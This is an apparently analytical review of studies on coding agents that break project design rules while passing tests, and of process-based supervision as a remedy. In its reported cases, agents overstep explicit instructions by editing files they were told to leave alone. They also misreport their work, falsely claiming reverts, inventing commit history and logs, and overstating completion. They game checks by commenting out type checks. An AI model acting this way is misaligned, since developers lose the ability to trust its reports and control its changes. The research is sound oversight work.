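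One of the resulting rules requires a file-locking function to catch only the error that means the file is already in use and let other operating-system errors through.

These steps produced 10,885 candidate rules. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and accepted 90.4%. Annotators then checked all 2,458 links between rules and problems and kept 1,787. The finished benchmark has 495 problems from six projects, with an average of 3.6 rules per problem.

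Three language models each judge whether a patch satisfies a rule, violates it, or is neutral because the rule doesn't apply. A verdict of satisfied or violated needs two votes. A patch keeps the design if at least one rule applies and it satisfies every rule that does.

### What the tests revealed about the rules

Yu and colleagues tested three combinations of agent program and model on the easier set, and four models, all run with SWE-agent, on the harder set. The last two columns follow from their breakdown of passing and failing patches.

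| Model | Set | Passed the tests | Kept every applicable rule | Broke at least one rule | Kept the rules, among passing patches | Kept the rules, among failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easier | 76.95% | 42.80% | 36.21% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easier | 73.75% | 39.17% | 36.67% | 41% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | Easier | 70.25% | 32.64% | 43.39% | 36% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 42.69% | 50.20% | 37.15% | 53% | 48% |
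| GPT-5 | Harder | 30.43% | 39.13% | 41.11% | 45% | 39% |
| Kimi K2 | Harder | 18.18% | 40.71% | 43.08% | 41% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harder | 13.44% | 41.50% | 39.92% | 35% | 42% |

On the easier set, agents solved about three quarters of the problems but followed every applicable rule in well under half of their patches. No rule applied to between 13% and 24% of patches. The paper's figures aren't entirely consistent. Its text gives 75.95% as the highest pass rate on the easier set and 45.85% as the highest violation rate, and GPT-5's two design figures seem to be swapped.

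To measure how closely test results and design compliance go together, the team used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that passing patches keep the rules exactly as often as failing ones. A value of 1 means that the test result tells you for certain whether a patch kept them. With two yes-or-no questions, the formula is:

*V = √(χ² ÷ n)*

Here *n* is the number of patches, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if passing the tests and keeping the rules were unrelated. On the easier set, Kimi K2 produced 242 patches, of which 170 passed the tests and 79 kept the rules. If the two were unrelated, about 56 of those 79 would have passed, but 62 did, which gives a V of 0.1157. That was the highest of the seven values (the paper's summary rounds it down to 0.11), and none of the seven associations was statistically significant.

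Passing the tests was very weak evidence that a patch kept the rules. On the easier set, patches that kept the rules passed only 1.07 to 1.18 times as often as patches that broke them.

Yu and colleagues write that they left neutral cases out of this calculation, but their published values match a calculation that counts neutral patches as failing to keep the rules. V therefore mixes patches that broke a rule with patches to which no rule applied, so the paper doesn't directly give the number of passing patches that broke a rule. Based on its figures, the share on the easier set was at least 27% to 29%, depending on the agent, and at most 47% to 62%.

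### A fix that Django had already withdrawn

In one SWE-Shield problem, a database query in Django, a framework for building websites, returned duplicate results. An early patch called `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. The patch passed the tests, and the project accepted it. Developers later found that `distinct()` didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, so they reverted the patch, and the problem stayed open for nearly ten years.

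Reviewers of a new pull request then compared keeping `distinct()`, removing duplicates in Python after the query with `dict.fromkeys()`, and using `Exists()`, which has the database check only whether a matching row exists and so avoids creating duplicates. They chose `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

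It's fair to call the patch a departure, because Django's developers had tried that solution and withdrawn it. But it's also partly an ordinary fault in behaviour, since a test that ran the right query on PostgreSQL could have caught it. A test of the output wouldn't reveal that a web page skips the clinic's booking layer if the page returns the same rows.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a purer example. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which every warning in a program must use. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to the same place, so the user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changed the function to write to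 a file, the file would contain only the first line of each warning. The patch fails the benchmark's rules for this task.

### Telling the agent the rules

Agents often still break these rules after being told what they are. Yu and colleagues let each agent write a patch, then gave it the rules linked to that problem and told it to revise its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, with its violation rate falling from 37.15% to 30.80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. No model got below 30%, and every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising.

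In one case, a rule required the agent to use a project's existing minimum and maximum functions wherever they were available. The agent's revision checked for them but didn't try them first, so it sometimes used its own version instead.

The result suggests that missing knowledge explains some violations but not most of them. This conclusion is tentative because the agents got the rules only after they had a solution, when following one might mean undoing code that worked. They might have done better with the rules from the start. The paper also describes no comparison group that revised its patches without seeing the rules, so a second attempt alone may account for part of the improvement. And if the models acting as judges wrongly marked some patches as violations, no revision could be expected to fix those.

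### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked the broader question of whether a patch is good enough to merge. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes a small early comparison in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

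Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or type annotations, and one didn't do the main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing such a patch would take 26 minutes on average, while the tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. Four patches are too few to estimate how often passing patches are fit to merge. Even if half were, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they didn't review human-written patches in the same way.

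METR (2026) corrected most of these weaknesses. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used 31 that had failed as a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before.

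The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the reviews and divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points, and maintainers would have merged only a third to a half of the patches that passed.

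According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after the adjustment. Maintainers could reject a patch because it was badly written or ignored the project's standards, because it broke other code, or because it didn't solve the problem, so this figure doesn't measure how often patches depart from the design. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The reasons also varied between models. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models, while the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

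The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while the human patches had already been reviewed and revised. METR accepts that better prompts or a round of feedback might fix many of the faults. But someone has to notice a fault before giving feedback on it, and a developer who merges whatever passes the tests gets the agent's uncorrected first attempt.

In other ways the review was lenient. METR removed stray debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches in the earlier study.

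### How reliable the measurements are

The judges in SWE-Shield are language models. At least two of the three agreed in 95.25% of cases, though three judges choosing at random among three labels would do so in 78%. Comparing the models with human experts is a better check, and their verdicts matched on 80.8% of a sample of 318 patches. Yu and colleagues also report a kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, of 0.79. With three labels, 80.8% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.75, so the 0.79 may describe something else, such as agreement between the two experts.

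The judges' error rate is near a fifth, so the violation rates are only approximate. Errors add up when a patch has several rules to satisfy. If the judges wrongly saw a violation in one verdict out of ten, a patch that followed all three rules that applied to it would be recorded as breaking at least one 27% of the time. Missed violations would lower the recorded rate.

Random errors also make two measures look less related than they are. Both the design verdicts and the tests contain errors, and OpenAI found overly strict tests in SWE-benchVerified. The true link between passing tests and following the design rules is therefore probably stronger than the published V suggests, but it is unlikely to be strong. Even if a fifth of the design verdicts were wrong at random, correcting for that would raise the highest V only to about 0.2.

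Some of the mined rules come from the review of the pull request that solved the problem, so they may not have been part of the intended design when the agent did its work. The agent starts from the code as it was before that pull request, so it couldn't have read the discussion, and in some cases the maintainers may not have decided yet. The choice of `Exists()` in Django is an example. Such a rule shows what the maintainers eventually wanted, which makes it a good standard for the finished patch, but breaking it is weak evidence that the agent ignored something it could have known.

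The four models on the harder set broke 377 different rules between them, and only 35 of these (9.3%) were broken by all four. Yu and colleagues see these 35 as a shared core of rules that current models miss. For each of the other 342, at least one model produced a patch that didn't break the rule, so most of the broken rules were possible to follow. Some of those patches may have avoided breaking a rule only because they solved the problem in a way to which it didn't apply.

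SWE-Shield has no human violation rate to compare with the agents'. Yu and colleagues found that some of the developers' own accepted patches break the rules, but they don't say how many. METR's 68% shows how much a human baseline matters, because a reader who saw only the agents' results would have blamed every rejection on the agents.

In METR's study, each scikit-learn patch went to only one of the project's two maintainers, so the results don't show how often the two would have agreed. The adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had one reviewer, its large gap could reflect the project's standards or that person's. The maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of their objections to human work were about finishing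 touches. When METR counted patches more than 80% of the way there as successes, the agents' success rates were still only about half their test pass rates.

Approval by a maintainer is an imperfect standard, since maintainers can merge a patch that isn't sound or reject one that doesn't break the design. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to have made software faster. On the main workload, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old, slow code.

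### Newer models

All the models in SWE-Shield and in METR's two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced them. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were state of the art at release. The studies therefore don't show whether the gap is growing or closing.

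FrontierCode is the closest thing to a newer replication. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, each with a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. Blockers can concern the size of a change or how it is built, as well as its behaviour. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50.

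These results show that newer models still often fell short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks, but they don't show how often the tests missed these failures. A zero can come from either a failed test or a design fault, and Lu and colleagues don't report the two separately. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and its results are hard to check because it doesn't plan to release the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info". Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, so scores from June shouldn't be compared with those on its current leaderboard.

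### Which rates can be compared

Comparisons are safest within one study. On SWE-Shield's harder set, four models used the same agent program on the same problems, under the same rules, so it's fair to say Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke rules less often than the others, though only by a few points. It's also fair to compare the violation rates before and after the agents saw the rules, and to compare the test results with the maintainers' verdicts on the same patches in METR's study.

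SWE-Shield's easier and harder sets are not directly comparable. They use different projects and mostly different agent programs. The harder set also has more rules per problem, about 4.1 compared with 3.1 on the easier set, so each patch has more chances to break one.

METR's "roughly half" and SWE-Shield's violation rates of 36% to 43% measure different things, so they shouldn't be combined. METR's figure covers only patches that passed the tests, and it includes patches that didn't solve the problem. SWE-Shield's rates cover all patches and count only violations of its rules. DevIntent's violation rates differ from both because they come from single functions with requirements deliberately left out of the request.

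In the sharpest contrast, Dente and colleagues found that at most 0.7% of the runs that passed their tests failed a structural check. Their requests stated the structure and their checks were broad, whereas SWE-Shield's rules were mostly unstated and concerned details such as which errors to catch. The results may differ partly because agents follow a structure they have been told about. But agents that were told SWE-Shield's rules still broke at least one in more than 30% of their patches, so how detailed the rules are, or how the judges apply them, probably matters too. Giving one agent both kinds of rule from the start, and having people check the results, would help separate these explanations.

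## Why agents depart from a design and do not report it

Agents often break a project's design rules even after seeing them, as in SWE-Shield, so ignorance of the design can't fully explain the departures. Agents may also depart from a design because their training rewards something else, they lose track of an instruction, the existing code follows a different design, or they guess what an unclear request means. An agent can do any of this without intending to deceive anyone.

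### Two solutions with the same reward

AI companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. For programming tasks, passing the tests is a convenient condition for the reward because a computer can check it without anyone reading the code.

Suppose one training task is to add a page of video consultations to a service like the clinic's, where only the booking layer may access the database. The agent could do it in either of two ways:

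| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Extends the booking layer and calls it | Queries the database from the page |
| Actions needed | 40 | 12 |
| Tests passed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Keeps the design | Yes | No |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses A, and let *R(A)* and *R(B)* be the average rewards for the two solutions. In the simplest model of this training, the push towards A is proportional to:

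*p × (1 − p) × [R(A) − R(B)]*

When the rewards are equal, training does not shift the agent toward either choice. It never makes B less likely, however often the agent chooses it, so any habit the model already had remains.

In practice the rewards may not be equal, because a longer job has more chances to go wrong. If A passes the tests 80% of the time and B passes 90% of the time, an agent that starts out choosing each equally often gets a push of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.025, where the minus sign means towards B. A difference of that size is plausible, because agents in the study by Dente and colleagues scored about 9 points lower when the request required a layered architecture. A limit on the number of actions would favour B further. Process-based supervision could distinguish the two solutions by also rewarding how the agent builds the code.

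Some reports from users fit this account. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an academic reports that Claude Code tended to look for the smallest patch that satisfied the current tests. Sometimes it identified the root cause of a bug, then said that fixing it would be a lot of work and chose the simplest fix. But the academic also suggests that a model could learn this habit before any reinforcement learning, from training on human code, much of which was patched under tight deadlines.

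Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 122 of 547 failures reported by users of AI coding tools partly to "reward exploitation". In one, an agent dealt with type errors by commenting out the code that checked the data. We would expect this from an agent trained to make errors go away, but a bug report can't show how the model was trained. The equal-reward argument is sound for any reward that ignores the design, but how much of agents' behaviour it explains depends on what else their developers reward.

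### Instructions that lose force during a session

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code would keep following a very simple instruction. The project's context file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked each function for it. The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. In sessions without the instruction, no function had the comment.

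In the main set of sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 63% of functions had it. McMillan varied the length of the context file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction within the file, split the guidance among several files, and added a second file that contradicted the instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect.

The agent became less likely to comply as the session went on. With each further function it wrote, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 6.3%). Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying. If the agent had an 80% chance of marking one function, its chance ten functions later would be about 69%.

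The decline was steep when the agent built an analytics page and absent on average when it added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still marked 55% of the functions after that, which it wouldn't have done if it had forgotten the instruction. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and presents it as a finding for others to replicate. After allowing for differences between tasks, he found no detectable relation between following the instruction and passing the tests, so the test results would not have revealed the omissions.

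### Instructions that a summary drops

In longer sessions, the instruction may disappear altogether. When the model's context is nearly full, most harnesses have a model summarise the session, then discard the earlier text and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and the instruction is lost if the summary omits it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined the summaries from 44 real coding sessions. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated, and another to judge whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 19% overall, but the loss depended on the kind of constraint:

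| Kind of constraint | Example at the clinic | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Send a reminder the day before | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Ask before changing the availability function | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch the payment code | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a record of what it mustn't touch. An agent can also recover a lost feature requirement from the half-finished code, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Losing prohibitions would produce departures that tests miss, in which the features work but the code breaks constraints on how it should be built.

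Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In a second experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's.

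If an agent loses a rule and later breaks it, forgetting may not be the cause. Salle and colleagues found that agents that cheated on these tasks started before the first summary. The researchers didn't measure whether the constraints lost from real sessions affected the finished software.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the causal link more directly, using office tasks instead of programming projects. Each of seven models received a rule, such as a spending limit, and later a request that would break it. With the rule still in context, no model broke it. After a deliberately short summary, the models broke it in 30% of trials, with rates from 0% to 59%. Reinserting the rule after the summary returned the rate to 0% for all seven.

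Chen also separated forgetting from the effect of a long conversation. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long conversation that still contained it. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when given a summary that omitted it, and in 0% when the same summary included it. This is strong evidence that summaries can cause violations, though a harness that writes longer summaries should lose fewer rules. In a smaller trial, summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points when a user had given the rule in conversation, but caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness preserves.

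Longer contexts may already be reducing the problem. Among the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, reports of agents forgetting the state of a project or the limits of a session peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to 5 in January 2026. They think wider use of models with longer contexts may explain the fall, but the reports rarely include which version a user had.

### Existing code that contradicts the rule

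An agent reads far more code than instructions, and the code may already break the design's rules. Suppose nine of the clinic's web pages query the database directly, and an agent writing a tenth has a one-sentence instruction to use the booking layer. Developers usually want agents to copy the surrounding code, but here that habit can lead the agent to depart from the design.

The SWE-Maintain agent did something similar when it copied its own faulty way of splitting text, but that is only one case, and it concerns a fault rather than a written rule.

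McMillan's results are also what we would expect if agents learn from unmarked code to leave functions unmarked. None of the existing functions had the `// @tracked` comment, and compliance was lowest, at 45.1%, on the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code. On a new page of similar size it was 71.3%. Compliance was also 11 percentage points lower in a larger project. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and McMillan warns against concluding that agents follow instructions less well whenever they modify code. A better experiment would use the same task in two copies of a project, one that follows the rule throughout and one that breaks it.

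### Comments that argue against the rule

Code can also contain comments, or notes for other programmers, that contradict the context file. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested how agents respond to such contradictions in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They used OpenCode, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each run consisted of 12 programming requests in random order, and each model did ten runs of every experiment.

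A rule in the project's AGENTS.md file put one value above another, such as convenience above security. In half the experiments, the code also contained comments in favour of the opposing value, some mild and others more insistent. The researchers then swapped the two values in the rule and the comments to see whether the agents resisted pressure equally in both directions.

The researchers designed each rule so that a program could detect violations by searching the agent's code for a pattern. For example, if the rule was to send user records without removing personal details, the program looked for the setting that controls whether those details are removed. A language model also looked for signs that the agent had broken the rule knowingly.

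| Rule favouring the less protective choice | Result when comments argued against it |
|---|---|
| Send user records with personal details included | GPT-5 mini went from no violations without the comments to violations in nearly every case, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly |
| Write the passwords of test accounts into the code | Violations by GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 rose over the session |
| Reuse an earlier login check for speed | GPT-5 mini broke the rule every time by the ninth request, while the other two models rarely did |

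GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 readily abandoned rules that weakened privacy or security, but hardly ever abandoned rules that protected them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly from a privacy rule. Saebo and colleagues conclude that models hold some values more strongly than others and are more likely to break instructions that conflict with those values.

Many developers would be glad if an agent refused to write passwords into code, but the refusal is still a departure from the design. If the agent doesn't mention it, the developer can't explain why the exception was safe. Arguably, the agents weren't disobeying anybody, because some of the comments looked like instructions from people with authority over the project. A new employee might reasonably follow a recent warning instead of an older file, but a sensible one would also tell somebody about the conflict.

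Violations generally became more common as a run went on, particularly with the comments present. The agent had also read more of the comments by then, so this doesn't show that long sessions alone cause drift. Without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to write the test passwords into the code as instructed. The language model found no stated plan to break the rule in those runs, so the agents may not have broken it deliberately. The projects were small, the rules somewhat artificial, and the models neither large nor recent, so the direction of the results is more useful than the rates.

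### Unclear requests and unasked questions

The clinic didn't say in its request for refunds whether they applied when the clinic itself cancelled. An agent could ask, but asking has drawbacks in both training and use. If the reward comes only from running tests on finished code, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward, while one that guesses has some chance of passing. In a long unattended run, a question can also leave the work idle until somebody returns.

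However, agents can ask questions instead of guessing silently. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a question instead of code in 38 of 150 trials (25%), though nobody was there to answer. It did so in 40% of trials without a context file and 18% of those with one, perhaps because the file contained some of the answers. Sonnet 4.6 produced code in every trial. But Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different default settings, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

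Guessing can be expensive when a request omits something the developer takes for granted. In a case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent didn't check the data's size or the prices, and chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 MB of data without warning the developer. Six months later, the developer got a bill for about $2,400, when roughly $30 should have been enough. The services worked, and the developer may never have mentioned a budget, but almost anyone would have wanted to know the price first.

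### Why the final report omits the departure

An agent may depart from a design for one reason and fail to report the departure for another. For example, it might query the database directly because that takes fewer steps, then leave this out of its report because nothing in its context marks it as important.

An agent can report a departure only if it recognises one. Suppose a summary has dropped the clinic's ban on new packages. The agent can then add a package, find no conflict with the instructions it can still read, and report the work "completed as requested". The same happens if it misread the request at the start. McMillan found that the agent explicitly acknowledged the `// @tracked` instruction in only 112 of 1,150 sessions, and even in those it left 28% of functions unmarked. So an agent's mention of a rule is weak evidence that it has checked its work against that rule.

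Reports also leave things out because a few sentences may have to cover a hundred actions. After compaction, the agent may be summarizing a summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect the errors in a compacted context from that context alone. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that a summary can contain a plan its writer made up, which the agent can't later distinguish from an established fact. At the clinic, a summary might say "refunds go through the payment provider" when the agent has written only a stub. The agent could then repeat the claim in its final report without inventing anything at that point.

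*RECAP* (2026) tries to improve such summaries by training the agent to behave after compaction as it would have with the full history. This is a more direct training signal for the summaries than whether the task eventually succeeded. But an agent that was ignoring a rule before compaction could learn to keep ignoring it.

Training may also favour reports that make the work sound complete. If the reward depends only on the tests, an agent gets the same reward whether or not it reports the direct database query, so training doesn't encourage it to do so. If people or AI systems also rate the reports without inspecting the code, they may rate "all ten requirements complete" higher than "seven complete, three missing". In *AgentSWE*, all nine of the reports that the record contradicted claimed completion. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because an agent that overlooked a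 gap in its work would also overstate what it had done.

### Documented false claims

Some false reports are hard to explain as omissions. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that changed a configuration file after a developer had told it to leave existing code alone. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the file and a comparison showed no changes, but the changes were still there. In another case, an agent rewrote part of a program it had been told to preserve. After the new code crashed, the agent gave a false account of the project's commit history.

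Such claims are common among the 547 incidents in the study. In 86 of them, the agent claimed without support to have done something. In 53 it made up evidence, such as a fake log, and in 50 it presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound. An incident can belong to more than one group. Al Hasan and Biswas call the first group "deception" but say that the word describes what the agent wrote, not what it intended. They selected the incidents from 16,586 public issue reports because something had gone wrong, so the counts don't measure how often agents make false claims in ordinary use.

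The agent in the second case later said it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its mistake. The agent wrote this apparent confession in reply to an angry user, and may have written what the conversation seemed to call for. The record of its commands is better evidence. If the agent never ran the command that shows the commit history, its account of that history had no basis. If it ran the command and then reported something different, it becomes more likely that the agent misread or misrepresented the history.

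### Whether the request was to blame

When a developer complains about a departure, the agent may have done exactly what the request said, because the developer left out the requirement it supposedly broke. Underspecified requests probably explain many of the violations in DevIntent, where some hidden requirements were impossible to guess, and some of those in SWE-Shield, where the agents first worked without seeing the rules. The cloud database is a borderline case.

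This explanation is much weaker when the instruction was explicit. An instruction to add `// @tracked` is hard to misunderstand, yet the agent left the comment out of more than a third of functions. The models in Chen's study followed a rule perfectly while it was in their context and broke it after a summary left it out, so the wording can't have been the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas classify 221 of their 547 incidents (40%) as violations of an explicit constraint or instruction, though public reports often leave out the exact prompt, and an annoyed user may remember it as clearer than it was.

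An unclear request also can't excuse a false report. Whether the agent reverted a file doesn't depend on how the developer worded the task. If the request could be read in more than one way, the agent could have said which reading it chose.

### Telling the causes apart

The finished code often looks the same whatever the cause. If the clinic's video page queries the database directly, the agent may have been unable to extend the booking layer, lost the rule, misunderstood it, or taken the shortest route to passing tests. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the task with one thing changed:

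| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Give the agent the same rule in a short session with no other task | It still can't follow the rule |
| Forgetting | Repeat the rule just before the agent writes the page | Violations fall sharply |
| Ambiguity | Replace the rule with a wording that independent readers all understand in the same way | Violations fall without any reminder later in the session |
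| Gaming | Repeat the rule to every agent, but tell only half that a check will enforce it | Agents that expect the check comply more often |

Both groups in the last comparison need a reminder of the rule, because any mention of a check also reminds the agent of it. Even then, a difference between the groups would show only that agents respond to checks. Evidence of gaming would be stronger if the session's record showed the agent considering the rule and then deciding not to follow it because no test covered it.

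Existing studies fill in parts of this table. Chen's experiment supports forgetting as the explanation when a summary removes a rule. Inability can't explain most of the missing `// @tracked` comments, since the agent added the same comment to other functions in the same session. The patches in SWE-Shield are harder to classify, because agents that had just seen the rules might still have found some of them difficult or unclear.

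Researchers need a separate test to find out why the agent didn't report the departure. After the agent finishes, they could show a fresh copy of the same model the original request and the changed code, and ask it to list any departures. If the fresh copy misses the direct database query, the model probably can't recognise the problem reliably. If it finds the query, the first copy could probably have reported it too. It is then more likely that the first copy had lost track of the rule, never checked its work against it, or noticed the departure and left it out of the report.

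## The case for supervising process rather than outcomes

A reward that depends only on test results is the same for a page that uses the booking layer and a page that bypasses it, if both pass the tests. One remedy is to judge how the agent works as well as what it delivers. Researchers developed the arguments for doing so mostly with other tasks in mind, and only some of them apply to software.

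### Two kinds of supervision

*The spectrum* (2022), part of an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun for the research organisation Ought, describes a range of ways to build AI systems. At one end, outcome-based supervision adjusts a system according to how well its final results score. At the other, process-based supervision depends on whether each part of the work is the right thing to do, given what people understand about the task. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Many systems fall in between. A question-answering system might follow steps that people designed, but learn which search terms to use from ratings of its final answers.

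*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to language models. Outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, and process-based approaches supervise each step of the reasoning, including the last. Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't make the supervision process-based, because the reward may still depend only on the answer. A person who scores a step by the result it led to is also supervising outcomes.

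The idea is older than either paper. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it through the writer Holden Karnofsky to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 proposal by Christiano for agents that choose actions their overseer would approve of.

### Training a model and checking its work

Process and outcome supervision can each be used to train a model or to oversee its work. In training, each judgement changes the model slightly, and over many thousands of attempts the model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently. In oversight, the judge decides whether to accept, correct or stop one piece of work, without changing the model.

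The clinic's developer can't change how an AI company trained the agent, but can ask for a plan and reject it. Reading one plan takes a few minutes. To train the agent on its process, the company would need judgements of steps from a huge number of training runs, and the agent might learn to please the judge. Process-based oversight could therefore be worthwhile even if process-based training is impractical.

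### Behaviour, code and steps

Suppose the clinic's video page queries the database directly. The developer could judge three different things:

| What the developer judges | How | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The product's behaviour | Tests or a demonstration | The page lists the right appointments |
| The finished code | Reading it or running a structural check | The page bypasses the booking layer |
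| The steps that produced the code | Reading plans, commands and intermediate versions | The agent began to extend the booking layer, then gave up after a test failed |

Reviewing finished code still evaluates the outcome, though in more detail than running tests. Most of the evidence that passing tests hide departures comes from people or models reading finished patches, as in SWE-Shield and METR's study of maintainers. That evidence supports reading the code, but it doesn't show that anyone also has to examine the agent's steps, which usually takes much longer.

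The agent's steps can still reveal things that the finished code does not. An agent might try out its cancellation code on the clinic's live database, or claim to have made a trial payment that it never made, and the finished code would look the same either way. Checking the steps also lets a developer catch a problem earlier than checking the finished service would. A developer who sees a plan to store pets' names as text can object before the agent builds the booking form, the calendar and the reminders on that choice.

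Whether something counts as a step or a result depends on the scale. A pull request is the result of one session but a step in a project that lasts for years, so a developer who reviews every pull request supervises the project's process by judging the outcome of each session.

### The argument and its premises

The case for supervising process rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outcome checks measure only part of what the person in charge wants.
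2. Selecting for good results on those checks favours work that exploits the difference.
3. People who understand a task can judge whether a step is sensible before they see where it leads.
4. So judging the steps brings in some of what the outcome checks leave out.

The first premise holds for coding agents, since tests can't try every input and some properties of a design never show up in behaviour. A critic could accept this and propose better outcome measures, such as rewarding an agent for passing structural checks as well as tests. That would help with any rule somebody has written down, but much less with choices whose benefits arrive late, such as a data model that turns out to be useful when the vet asks for a new report a year later. Ought makes a similar point about long-range forecasting and policy, where collecting outcomes is expensive or impossible. Uesato and colleagues suggest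 using outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process otherwise. The translation of Bun came fairly close to having such a measure.

The second premise is only sometimes true. Training pushes an agent towards a departure only if the departure earns more reward on average, as the table of stored answers did in Zhao and colleagues' compiler task. The usual response is to notice the exploit and change the reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching and consider it reasonable for most current systems. But patching can't correct an exploit that nobody notices, and nobody may complain about a direct database query for months.

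How well the third premise holds depends on what counts as a step. "Opened the bookings file" gives an overseer little to approve or reject, but the clinic's developer could reject "I'll query the database from the page because that's shorter" in seconds. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately. However, people often delegate a task because they don't understand it, and a developer who knows nothing about cryptography can't judge a plan for checking signatures. The only good options then are to involve somebody who does understand it or to use an established library. For decisions about layers, data and scope, the developer is usually the best judge available, and these are the decisions on which tests are weakest.

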